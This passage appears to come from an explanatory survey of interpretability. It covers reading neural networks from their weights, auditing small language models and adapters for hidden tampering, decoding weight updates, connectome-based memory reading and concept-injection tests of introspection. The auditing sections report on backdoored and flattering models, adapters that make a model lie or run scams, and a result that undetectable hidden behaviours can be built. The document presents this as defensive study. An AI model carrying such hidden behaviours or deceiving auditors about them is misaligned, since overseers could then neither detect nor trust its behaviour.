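All the methods described so far need an input. Causal tracing, for example, starts from a prompt about the fact being traced. But the weights and the network's design together determine what the network will do with every possible input, including ones nobody has tried. Atkinson (2024) asked in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* why researchers don't train a second model to turn weights into an interpretation.

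### Different numbers, same network

One reason is that a single weight means little until you combine it with others. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

The output is the size of the gap between the two inputs, regardless of which is larger. If the last line were h₁ − h₂, the output would be a − b, whose sign also shows which input is larger. Both networks have the same first layer, so nobody could tell from that layer alone which calculation the network performs.

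Different sets of weights can also produce the same calculation. For any positive number s, max(0, s·z) equals s·max(0, z), so you can multiply all the weights going into a unit by s and divide the weight coming out of it by s without changing the output. You can also list the units in any order, as long as each keeps its own weights. Network B in this table is network A with its units swapped and rescaled, using s = 4 for one and s = 1/2 for the other. Network C is network A with one sign changed.

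| Network | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Weights out | Output for a = 5, b = 2 | Output for a = 2, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −4, 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 3 | −3 |

A and B have no weights in common except by coincidence of sign, but they always give the same answer. A and C differ in only one number, yet they often disagree. Comparing lists of weights would therefore wrongly suggest that A behaves more like C than B. In a layer with 28,672 neurons, like those of the 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the number of equivalent orderings has about 115,000 digits.

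Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, measured how much this matters. They trained small networks that each store one picture of a shape, then trained readers to identify the shape from the weights. A reader that used statistics of the weights was right 96.7% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 24.2% when they reordered and rescaled the units in ways that left every picture unchanged. Guessing among the six shapes would give 17%. A reader that ran the networks and used the resulting pictures scored 100% both times.

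Scaling every unit to a standard size before reading brought the statistical reader back to 97.5%. But a simpler reader, given the full list of weights in a standard size and order, reached only 71.7%. Standardizing the weights makes equivalent networks look alike, but the reader still has to infer what the networks do.

Atkinson instead trained the reader on many reordered copies of each network. The networks were 60,000 image classifiers, each retrained to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of object, and the reader had to identify which kind. The right answer was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time without the copies and 86.2% with them. Atkinson then scrambled the neurons of one layer without moving their weights to match, which should ruin the classifier. The reader still did much better than chance, so it was relying partly on general statistics of the weights, regardless of what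 the network would do.

### Weight Oracles

A language model might make a more flexible reader, because it can answer questions. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. Each transformer had a single layer and a residual stream of 8 numbers. They turned every row of its weight matrices into a token, tagged with the matrix it came from.

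First they tested whether the model could work out what a toy network would output. After about 2,000 training steps with no progress, it learned to multiply a row of weights by an activation and add up the products. But when it had to calculate a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stopped rising at 45%. The block adds its result to the residual stream, so its output still contains its input, and a classifier that used only the input also scored 45%. The model had found this shortcut and wasn't using the weight matrices.

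Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five passes, one for each matrix, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on new toys rose to 99%. Ordinary code could have done the whole calculation exactly, so the result matters only as evidence that a language model can learn to read weights but has trouble chaining the steps together.

Finding something wrong with a network may not require working through its calculations. In the second part of the work, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about harmless defects, such as whether a toy network had neurons that never switch on. They then tested it on 50 clean toy networks and 50 with a hidden behaviour of a kind it had not been trained on. On the main kind of hidden behaviour it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four kinds it scored 0.81, and between 0.74 and 0.89 on each.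 A hand-made statistical test did slightly better on one kind but no better than guessing on two others.

With the threshold set to catch 94% of the main kind, the oracle also flagged 20% of the clean toy networks. Suppose someone screens 10,000 networks, 100 of which have a hidden behaviour. The oracle would flag 94 of those 100 and 1,980 of the clean ones, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

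The two skills were also mostly separate. An oracle that started from the model trained to simulate toys scored 0.73 across the four kinds, compared with 0.81 for one trained from scratch. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical side effects of a hidden behaviour rather than the mechanism behind it. They expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million parameters, because each row of weights takes up a token.

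### GPT-6 Astra and the four games

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that a general-purpose model could read weights without special training. The group, at MIT, trained small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, then pasted all 17,253 weights of each into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They asked Astra which game the network had learned, and it had to answer in a single reply, with no calculator and no way to run code. Astra identified all four games, with a stated confidence of 99% for Breakout. Willison (2026) reproduces the prompt in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*.

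The group uses the term "weight-space programming" for this kind of reading and for writing and repairing weights. In its most widely shared result, Astra repaired a small Qwen model, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit stopped Qwen from getting stuck in loops and did not make it better at mathematics. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the summary makes it sound as if Astra worked by looking at raw numbers, when it wrote Python programs and ran the Qwen model. The repair is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a researcher's usual tools.

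Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute started repeating the experiments the day after the post appeared. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they showed the four game networks three times each to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the correct game in all 12 trials. When the numbers within each matrix were shuffled, both models fell to chance, so they had been using the weights and not just guessing from the prompt.

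However, they mostly used the first layer. Each network has 500 inputs, five for every square of a 10-by-10 grid, and the prompt labels the five with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". The inputs feed 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights each belong to a known square and a known kind of object. If nothing ever appears in a square during training, its weights aren't adjusted and stay near their small starting values. Large weights therefore mark the squares where something did appear. In Breakout, the large weights for the agent form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) turns these weights into a picture with three lines of code, and argues that a person could recognise at least three of the games from it.

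To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes. Astra described the three-by-three grid of holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier, less-trained network used only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. But Astra incorrectly described the player as catching a mole just by stepping on it. The player must also choose the action that otherwise does nothing while standing there.

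In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the asteroid's path well but never noticed the ship firing, and called the game Frogger every time. It did better in one of three attempts at a different shooting game, where the player stays in one row. "Up" and "down" had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down, so Astra inferred that they must do something else and suggested firing. It missed this in the other two attempts.

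In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) removed the board by using networks that played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 named three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. It can't have done this by reading a map of the board, but it may have known published lists of which byte holds, for example, the position of the paddle.

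### Picking out an altered language model

A safety auditor wants to know whether a language model has a hidden behaviour, and ideally which one. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models as plain text and asked it which of the two someone had tampered with. Other tests used pairs of adapters, which are files of changes to add to a model's weights. Astra could open the files but not run any code.

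| The altered member of the pair | Astra correct | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model altered throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| A model altered by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| An adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a hidden behaviour | 17 of 32 at best | 43% |

The last column treats every attempt as independent, which flatters the results, because the attempts reused the same few models and adapters.

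Astra never described the altered behaviour correctly. In the first test, a few rare tokens had input weights that looked trained in one model and untrained in the other. Astra noticed this in every run and concluded that these tokens triggered the hidden behaviour, but the difference was probably a side effect. In the second test, Astra mostly concluded that the model had learned to stop writing too early, but the model had learned to write gibberish. An auditor could use such a reading to decide which model to examine first, but not to determine what is wrong with it.

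Takehi and colleagues had found something similar with pairs of models in which one had learned to flatter its users. Astra failed to identify the flattering model from the weights alone in all four attempts, but succeeded with all three pairs when it could see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice. Kundu repeated the test with new pairs and Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the flattering model from the weights in all six runs, so the failure may not be general. Both Astra and Claude could analyse the weights with Python.

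Even much better methods of reading weights would have limits. Kabra and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2024 that someone can build a hidden behaviour into a network that no method can uncover in a feasible amount of time.

### Accurate arithmetic and familiar datasets

A test of Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers shows most clearly how these readings go wrong. For *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained networks with about 125,000 parameters on five sets of images and gave Claude the weights as text, but no tools.

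Claude used running averages stored with one network's weights to work out that its training had stopped after three steps. These averages start at 1, and each step keeps 90% of the old value. When the new data adds little, three steps leave about 0.9³ = 0.729, which was close to the stored values.

Claude also recognised the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small pictures in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. In the final layer, the vehicle outputs have similar patterns of weights, and so do the animal outputs. Claude found the two groups and named the dataset with 90% confidence. When asked a different question, it named all ten outputs correctly.

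It could have got the names by following features through the network, such as from wheel-like shapes to "truck", or by remembering the order in which CIFAR-10 always lists its classes. Ahmed tested this by renumbering the outputs, which moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. This didn't change the network's accuracy or the weights leading to each output.

| Output | Class at this position in the usual order | What the output now detects |
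|---|---|---|
| 2 | bird | airplane |
| 4 | deer | automobile |
| 5 | dog | ship |
| 7 | horse | truck |

Claude found the split again, with 2, 4, 5 and 7 on one side. It must have read this from the weights, because the split was in a new place. But it then assumed that the classes were in the standard order, and labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. It noticed that the outputs it took for "cat" and "dog" behaved oddly together, and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it did not consider that the order might have changed. Ahmed ran this control only once, but if Claude had traced wheels to an output, it seems very unlikely that it would have called that output a horse.

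Claude showed the same habit with the other networks. One classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude identified it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of CIFAR-10 animals. Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when it was for trees. When Ahmed shuffled all the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though with only 45% confidence, and said this was partly because the dataset is so common.

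Kundu found a similar division in small transformers that predict text one character at a time. In all 15 runs, Claude correctly included the attention head that copies earlier text in its answer. It could find this head by multiplying the matrices of different heads together, which shows what the heads do in combination without running the model. When asked what language each transformer had learned, Claude answered English all 15 times, although only one of the three models had learned English. The others had learned Python code and Japanese in Roman letters.

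These failures could partly reflect the ban on tools, since following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra 1,461 problems on small networks and let it write programs and run each network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems that can be answered from the weights alone, such as finding how large a network's output can get.

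Astra failed on 243 of the remaining problems, and 241 of these involved weights trained on data. Among the problems about reading a property of a network, it solved all 60 that mathematics could settle, but only 65 of the 126 that depended on how the network treats real data that Astra hadn't seen. It makes sense that the second kind is harder, because the weights determine what a network does with any picture but don't specify what pictures of cats look like. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest problems, so this limit may shift soon.

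### A network that is really a program

Astra can also write weights, and the networks it writes are far easier to read. Takehi and colleagues asked it for a network that plays Breakout, and it produced one in a single reply, without training. Goworek and colleagues repeated this, then gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights, along with the game's rules and source code. Each model, working separately, had to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network.

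Both Python translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. They also show the same mechanism. Two units register the ball's direction, four calculate where it will come down, and the second layer steers the paddle to that spot. Neither translation shows any connection to the bricks, because the network doesn't use them.

This worked so well because the network was a program from the start. Astra first decided on a strategy and what each unit should do, then chose weights to match. A network from ordinary training looks very different:

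| | Written by Astra | Trained on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | 4% | nearly all |
| Typical size of a weight in use | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | under 9 |

Astra's weights are large enough to switch its units fully on or off, so each unit corresponds to a yes-or-no condition in code. Nothing in training favors such a clear correspondence. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier are a compromise, since training sets their weights but most are zero.

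For many tasks there may be no short program to recover. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%, and training a network gives 97%. Astra could not write rules that captured what a trained network learns about the shape of a 9. Maier also points out that turning a program into weights is a real ability, but it is no evidence that the model understands weights that came from training.

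### Reading what further training changed

A weight update, the difference between a network's weights before and after further training, should be easier to read than the whole network because it leaves out everything the network had already learned. The units are also in the same order and on nearly the same scale in both versions, since one was trained from the other.

The same update can still be stored in different ways. LoRA, the format most adapters use, stores an update as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the update. Infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts all pairs with the same product to one standard form. A model that reads this form can then classify updates by attributes such as their intended task, without running the updated network.

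A classification is much less than a description. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a way to get sentences, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They start from a model M and many updates δ whose effects they know, because they chose the training data. They then train one extra adapter A so that the model with both δ and A added describes what δ changed. The order of addition makes no difference:

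(M + δ) + A = (M + A) + δ

On the left, an updated model receives an adapter that lets it describe its own changes. On the right, M + A is an interpreter, and the update is added for it to read. Both describe the same weights. The method still runs a network that contains the update, but not on the inputs that the new training was about, so it mostly removes the need to search for the right question.

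Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, object that such methods have worked only in narrow areas and readily produce false descriptions of updates that contain no information. Their reader uses the arrangement on the right, but they train all of its weights instead of an adapter. They made thousands of updates to Qwen3-14B, each teaching it one fact or one habit, and trained the reader to state what each update taught. The prompt asks what has changed without hinting at the subject. To discourage false descriptions, they used either no update or random noise in a quarter of the training examples, for which the correct response was to report nothing.

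The researchers then tried updates that the reader had not seen, and let it write up to 100 descriptions of each. They counted a success if another model judged any of the 100 to be correct. By this generous measure, the reader succeeded for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. A reader with a 1% chance of getting each fact right on any one try would have succeeded for 63% of them, so this reader's chance must be far below 1% for most facts. Someone with 100 descriptions would also have no way to tell which one was correct.

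The updates did contain the facts, because Chen and colleagues kept only those that Qwen could not give when asked before the update but could give afterwards. If one of these facts had been that Anna Kovacs is allergic to penicillin, the updated model would have answered a plain question about her allergies correctly, while the reader would most likely have missed the fact in 100 attempts. The reader did extract some information, because it gave the correct description a higher probability with the matching update than with another of the same type. The difference was about 13% per token, which was too small for the reader to find the right sentence among all possible ones.

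The task becomes much easier with a list of candidates. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a weight lens for updates that each gave a model a particular trait. For every candidate word w, it takes the direction τ that represents the word in the original model, scaled to length 1, and measures how strongly the update ΔW writes along it in each layer:

score(w) = Σ ‖τᵀ ΔW‖²

The sum covers the layers' matrices that write to the residual stream. The trait's name ranked at or near the top for nearly every update, and the updated model was never run.

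The results depend heavily on the details of the scoring. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried a looser version on three adapters for a text-based household game. It split each update into its strongest directions, translated each direction into a ranked list of words, and checked whether the game's commands topped any list. For every adapter, most of them did. But there are so many layers and directions, and each direction can be read forwards or backwards, that nearly every command will top at least one list.

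## Reading memory from the structure of a brain

An engineer can open the file that holds a network's weights, even if most of them are hard to interpret. The closest thing a brain has to that file is its synapses, and no instrument can measure them all while the brain is alive. A synapse is usually less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. In 2025, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing 523 million synapses. At that density, one fMRI voxel 2.6 mm on each side would contain about 9 billion. Tracing the wiring takes a resolution of around 10 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), about 260,000 times finer in each direction than the voxel.

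Light microscopes show far more detail than a scanner, but in a living mouse the type usually used for deep tissue reaches only 0.6 to 0.8 mm below the surface (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Electron microscopes easily resolve synapses, but they normally need tissue that is dead, dry and in a vacuum.

### From tissue to wiring map

A map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them is called a connectome. Making one with an electron microscope usually takes five steps:

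1. Preserve the brain. Chemicals such as aldehydes link its proteins together so that it keeps its shape, and heavy metals stain the cell membranes.
2. Cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. At 40 nm, a block one millimetre deep gives 25,000 slices.
3. Photograph every slice.
4. Line up the images and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of this. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start at one pixel inside a cell and find all the other pixels that belong to it. Other software marks the synapses.
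5. Correct the mistakes. If the software loses track of a thin branch, the neuron loses every synapse beyond the break. If it runs two neurons together, each seems to have the other's connections.

The last step, proofreading, is slow because people still do much of it. The McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025) describes CAVE, a system that lets many laboratories correct the same map. Volunteers and paid proofreaders used it to correct the fruit fly map.

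Alternatively, researchers can use expansion microscopy, swelling the preserved tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. This method can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopy mostly can't. X-ray microscopes can image thicker slices, so researchers need to cut fewer of them. Tracing synapses with either method still requires dead tissue.

### The largest maps

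The roundworm *C. elegans* was the first animal with a complete map. FlyWire, a project that combines automatic tracing with proofreading, finished mapping the brain of a female fruit fly in 2024. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the mouse map, known as MICrONS, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026) call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons in *A connectomics milestone*.

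| Map | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Images at 10 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole body (1986) | 0.002 mm³ | 300 | about 5,000, plus 2,000 onto muscles | 4 TB |
| Female fly, brain (2024) | 0.04 to 0.08 mm³ | 139,255 | over 50 million | 80 to 160 TB |
| Mouse, part of the visual cortex (2025) | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 523 million | 2,000 TB |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 0.054 mm³ | over 166,000 | 125 million | 108 TB |

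The last column assumes two bytes for every cube of tissue 10 nm wide. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such cubes, which take 2,000 TB. Actual file sizes differ because each project uses its own resolution. The synapse counts are less exact than they look. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main paper on the female fly, puts that brain's total at around 100 million, so the difference between the two flies' counts doesn't show that males have more synapses.

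The mouse map covers about 0.2% of the animal's brain and is unfinished. Princeton University (2025) announced that people had proofread a major portion of it, while Zanichelli and colleagues describe the proofreading as covering a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar piece of human cortex, researchers have identified about 16,000 neurons and fully proofread 104. At the resolution in the table, the data for a whole mouse brain would take up about a million terabytes, and for a human brain at least two billion.

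Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the female fly's brain would cost $14 million.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to 300 million to image and $7 to 21 billion to proofread, which means checking the software's work. That comes to $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think newer software has cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, which would make a mouse brain far cheaper to map. But Januszewski and Jain say that a fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and label.

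*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or around $86 billion for a human brain.

### What the wiring leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. It doesn't directly show which receptors a synapse has, or which ion channels determine how easily a neuron fires. Often it isn't clear whether a synapse has a positive sign, meaning it excites the next neuron, or a negative one, meaning it inhibits it. A brain map without these signs is ambiguous, since changing one sign was enough to make a small artificial network calculate something else. FlyWire reduces the problem by assigning a main neurotransmitter, the chemical a neuron uses to signal, to most of its neurons.

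The strength of a synapse is harder to determine. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, partly because they have room for more receptors, so researchers use size as a stand-in. For a 2019 revision of the worm map, researchers estimated strength by counting the consecutive slices in which a synapse appeared. But two synapses of the same size can have different receptors, or release their transmitter with different reliability.

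Another approach is to count the synapses between each pair of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of part of a young zebrafish's brainstem, with about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses, that set the strength of each connection this way:

wᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j onto neuron i, and the sum is the total number that neuron i receives. If 12 of the 100 synapses a neuron receives come from one partner, that connection has a strength of 0.12. The researchers relied on earlier studies for which neurons excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

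This is good evidence that a map can reveal what a circuit does without measurements of each synapse. But a map of one fish predicted activity in 20 others only because the circuit works similarly in all of them. Memories differ from one animal to another, so reading them may depend on the details that this method averages out.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm is the best test of how much a map can reveal about a brain, because biologists have had a map of its nervous system since 1986. John White and his colleagues spent about 15 years making it, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs from several worms. Researchers have since made about ten more maps, from worms of both sexes and different ages.

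A worm can learn to be more attracted to smells it has encountered with food, and to avoid temperatures it has encountered with harm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has tried to simulate the whole animal from its ion channels up. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet navigate by smell or temperature, and it can't learn. Signals pass from its simulated neurons to its body but not back. A newer model, BAAIWorm, responds to its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag.

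Part of the gap exists because researchers have recorded the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels. The wiring map is also an incomplete guide to how signals travel. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the signals often differed from what the wiring predicted. One reason is that neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Other researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, and none of these links appears in a wiring map.

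According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, research on the worm has found that the two kinds of map look very different, but that the wiring can still predict some of the neurons' activity.

### Switching on a memory

Neuroscientists can also look for one memory instead of mapping everything. To find an engram, the physical trace of a memory, they use a gene called *Fos*, which switches on briefly after a neuron has been active. In genetically altered mice, *Fos* can trigger a permanent label, so the cells that were active while a mouse learned something stay marked.

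In 2012, researchers used this to give the marked cells a protein that makes them respond to light. They had taught mice to fear a chamber by giving them mild shocks there. When they later shone light on the marked cells in the hippocampus, a brain area needed for forming such memories, the mice froze in fear even though they were somewhere else. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) lists later experiments in which researchers erased particular memories, created false ones and linked separate ones.

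These experiments show that the marked cells are part of the memory and that activating them is enough to bring on the fear. The experimenters know what the memory is about only because they trained the mouse and chose when to apply the label. Someone who received the mouse without its history could make it freeze, but couldn't tell from the cells which chamber it feared. The method also has to be in place before the mouse learns, so it can't be used to find memories formed earlier.

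Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, examined how such a trace appears in the wiring. They used a label visible under an electron microscope and a drug that limited labelling to around the time of the training. A week later they imaged blocks of the hippocampus, each about 110,000 cubic micrometres (the volume of a cube 0.048 millimetres wide) and containing about 200,000 synapses.

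Uytiepo and colleagues found no strong tendency for marked cells to connect preferentially with each other, so looking for groups of unusually well-connected cells may not be enough to read a memory. A classic theory predicts such groups because it holds that neurons active together during learning strengthen their connections with each other. Marked cells had about as many nerve endings as their neighbours, but more of these endings were multisynaptic boutons, which connect to several receiving sites at once. The cells these boutons connected to were not especially likely to be marked. Mice that explored the same place without shocks didn't show this increase in multisynaptic boutons.

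The label marked about 9% of the cells after training and 2.5% in untrained mice given the drug, so more than a quarter of the marked cells may have nothing to do with the memory, which could hide a modest preference. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a decrease in complex boutons, which also contact several sites, after the same type of training, so it isn't settled which structural changes to look for.

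Uytiepo and colleagues also found that marked cells in one part of the hippocampus needed a stronger current to fire than unmarked cells nearby. Wiring alone wouldn't show this difference. If part of a memory depends on how easily cells fire, reading it would require knowing about their ion channels as well as their connections.

### Is the memory in the structure at all?

There is strong evidence that long-term memories don't need continuous brain activity. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that memory and personality survive with no major change. Worms trained before freezing have also kept what they learned after thawing. Nobody has independently repeated the worm experiment, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which was co-written by one of the scientists who ran it.

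So something that outlasts the activity must hold the memory, but the evidence doesn't identify it. The tiny spines that carry many synapses can vanish in the cold and return in the same places on rewarming. A map made while they were gone wouldn't show them, although whatever allows them to return must still be there. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but nobody has found the equivalent unit for memory.

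In 2024, researchers surveyed 312 neuroscientists on what this means for reading a preserved brain. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related topics, and the other 279 were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. In the main scenario, a brain had been fixed with aldehydes and then stored at low temperature, and the procedure had worked perfectly.

| Question | Result |
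|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths? | 70.5% agree |
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot, including its molecules? | 45.6% agree, 32.1% disagree |
| Would the preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some memories? | median probability 41% |
| Could it support an emulation with the original's memories? | median 40% |
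| The same, with recordings from that brain while it was alive | median 62% |

The answers behind the 41% formed two clusters, one around 75% and the other around 10%, so the figure doesn't reflect a common view that the chances are a little below even. The engram specialists had a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but with so few specialists this could be chance. Oddly, the median for a full emulation is almost the same as for decoding only some memories, though an emulation should need much more information. Some respondents may think the structure holds either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

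Only 12.1% of the engram specialists and 7.3% of the others responded. The invitation didn't mention preserved brains, though, which reduces the risk that mainly enthusiasts replied. One of the three authors works for a foundation that promotes preserving people after death. Most respondents also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. If they are right, today's electron microscope maps would not be enough, however large they became.

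Aspirational Neuroscience, a group run by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offers $100,000 to anyone who decodes a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. The prize was still on offer in late 2025. Middlebrooks (2025) leads a panel of five experts on the question in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, recorded at a side event of that year's Society for Neuroscience conference. The podcast Brain Inspired lists proofreading and the definition of a non-trivial memory among the obstacles. The survey's examples of such a memory were a password and the route through a maze. By that standard, telling from a mouse's boutons that it had received shocks would hardly count, because the boutons don't show where it happened.

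The closest recent work on learning is a study of a weakly electric fish. *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction* maps a circuit that compares what the fish senses with what its brain predicts. Januszewski and Jain, whose team helped with the map, call the result the most complete model yet of how learning works in a vertebrate brain. It combines the wiring with other information about the circuit to explain how the fish learns, which is a different task from finding out what a particular fish has learned.

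### Running the copy instead of reading it

If nobody can decode the memory from the map, researchers could instead use the map to build a working model of the brain and test what it remembers. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal processes, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention. An accurate emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

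Researchers could test this by training an animal, preserving and mapping its brain, and checking whether an emulation of it behaves more like the trained animal than an emulation of an untrained animal does. If so, they could remove one kind of detail from the emulation at a time, such as synapse sizes, to find out which kinds the memory depends on. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either the map or the model of how neurons work could be wrong.

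Existing models fall well short of reading memories from a brain's structure. One built from the female fly's connectome partly reproduces how flies feed, but feeding is largely instinctive, so the result is little evidence that such models can recover individual memories. Researchers also lack the recordings needed to test these models. No experiment has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Google has released a preliminary dataset of both the activity and structure of one young zebrafish's brain, which should help researchers learn how to predict one from the other.

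*State of Brain Emulation 2025* considers emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons possible within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The neuroscientists in the survey were more cautious. Their median estimates for an emulation that behaves indistinguishably from the original were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

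## Asking the system, and how reading can change it

If researchers ever build an accurate brain emulation, they could test its memory by asking it questions. Anyone can already do this with a language model and get an answer in plain sentences, without a lens or verbalizer. But models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can give a convincing description of its own processing that has no connection to that processing. For example, an assistant may say it recommended a drug other than penicillin because of the user's allergy. Anyone who had read the conversation would give the same reason, even if the allergy had no effect on the recommendation.

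A self-report can be accurate without being a reading of the model's internal state. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer learned that description in training, not by inspecting its own design.

### Planting a thought

One way to test a self-report is to put something in the model's activations and ask about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called concept injection. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words:

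v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

Lindsey then gave the model a prompt that explained that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added the pattern, at various strengths, to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before writing the concept's name, and then identify the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a strong "bread" pattern makes a model write about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was wrong.

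Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 randomly chosen words, at the best injection strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. In one successful trial, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters, and the model immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

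Suppose a researcher injects a pattern in half of all runs. Given these figures, a correct report is strong evidence of an injection, but a missing report is only weak evidence against one. It lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to 44%, because the model fails to report four injections out of five.

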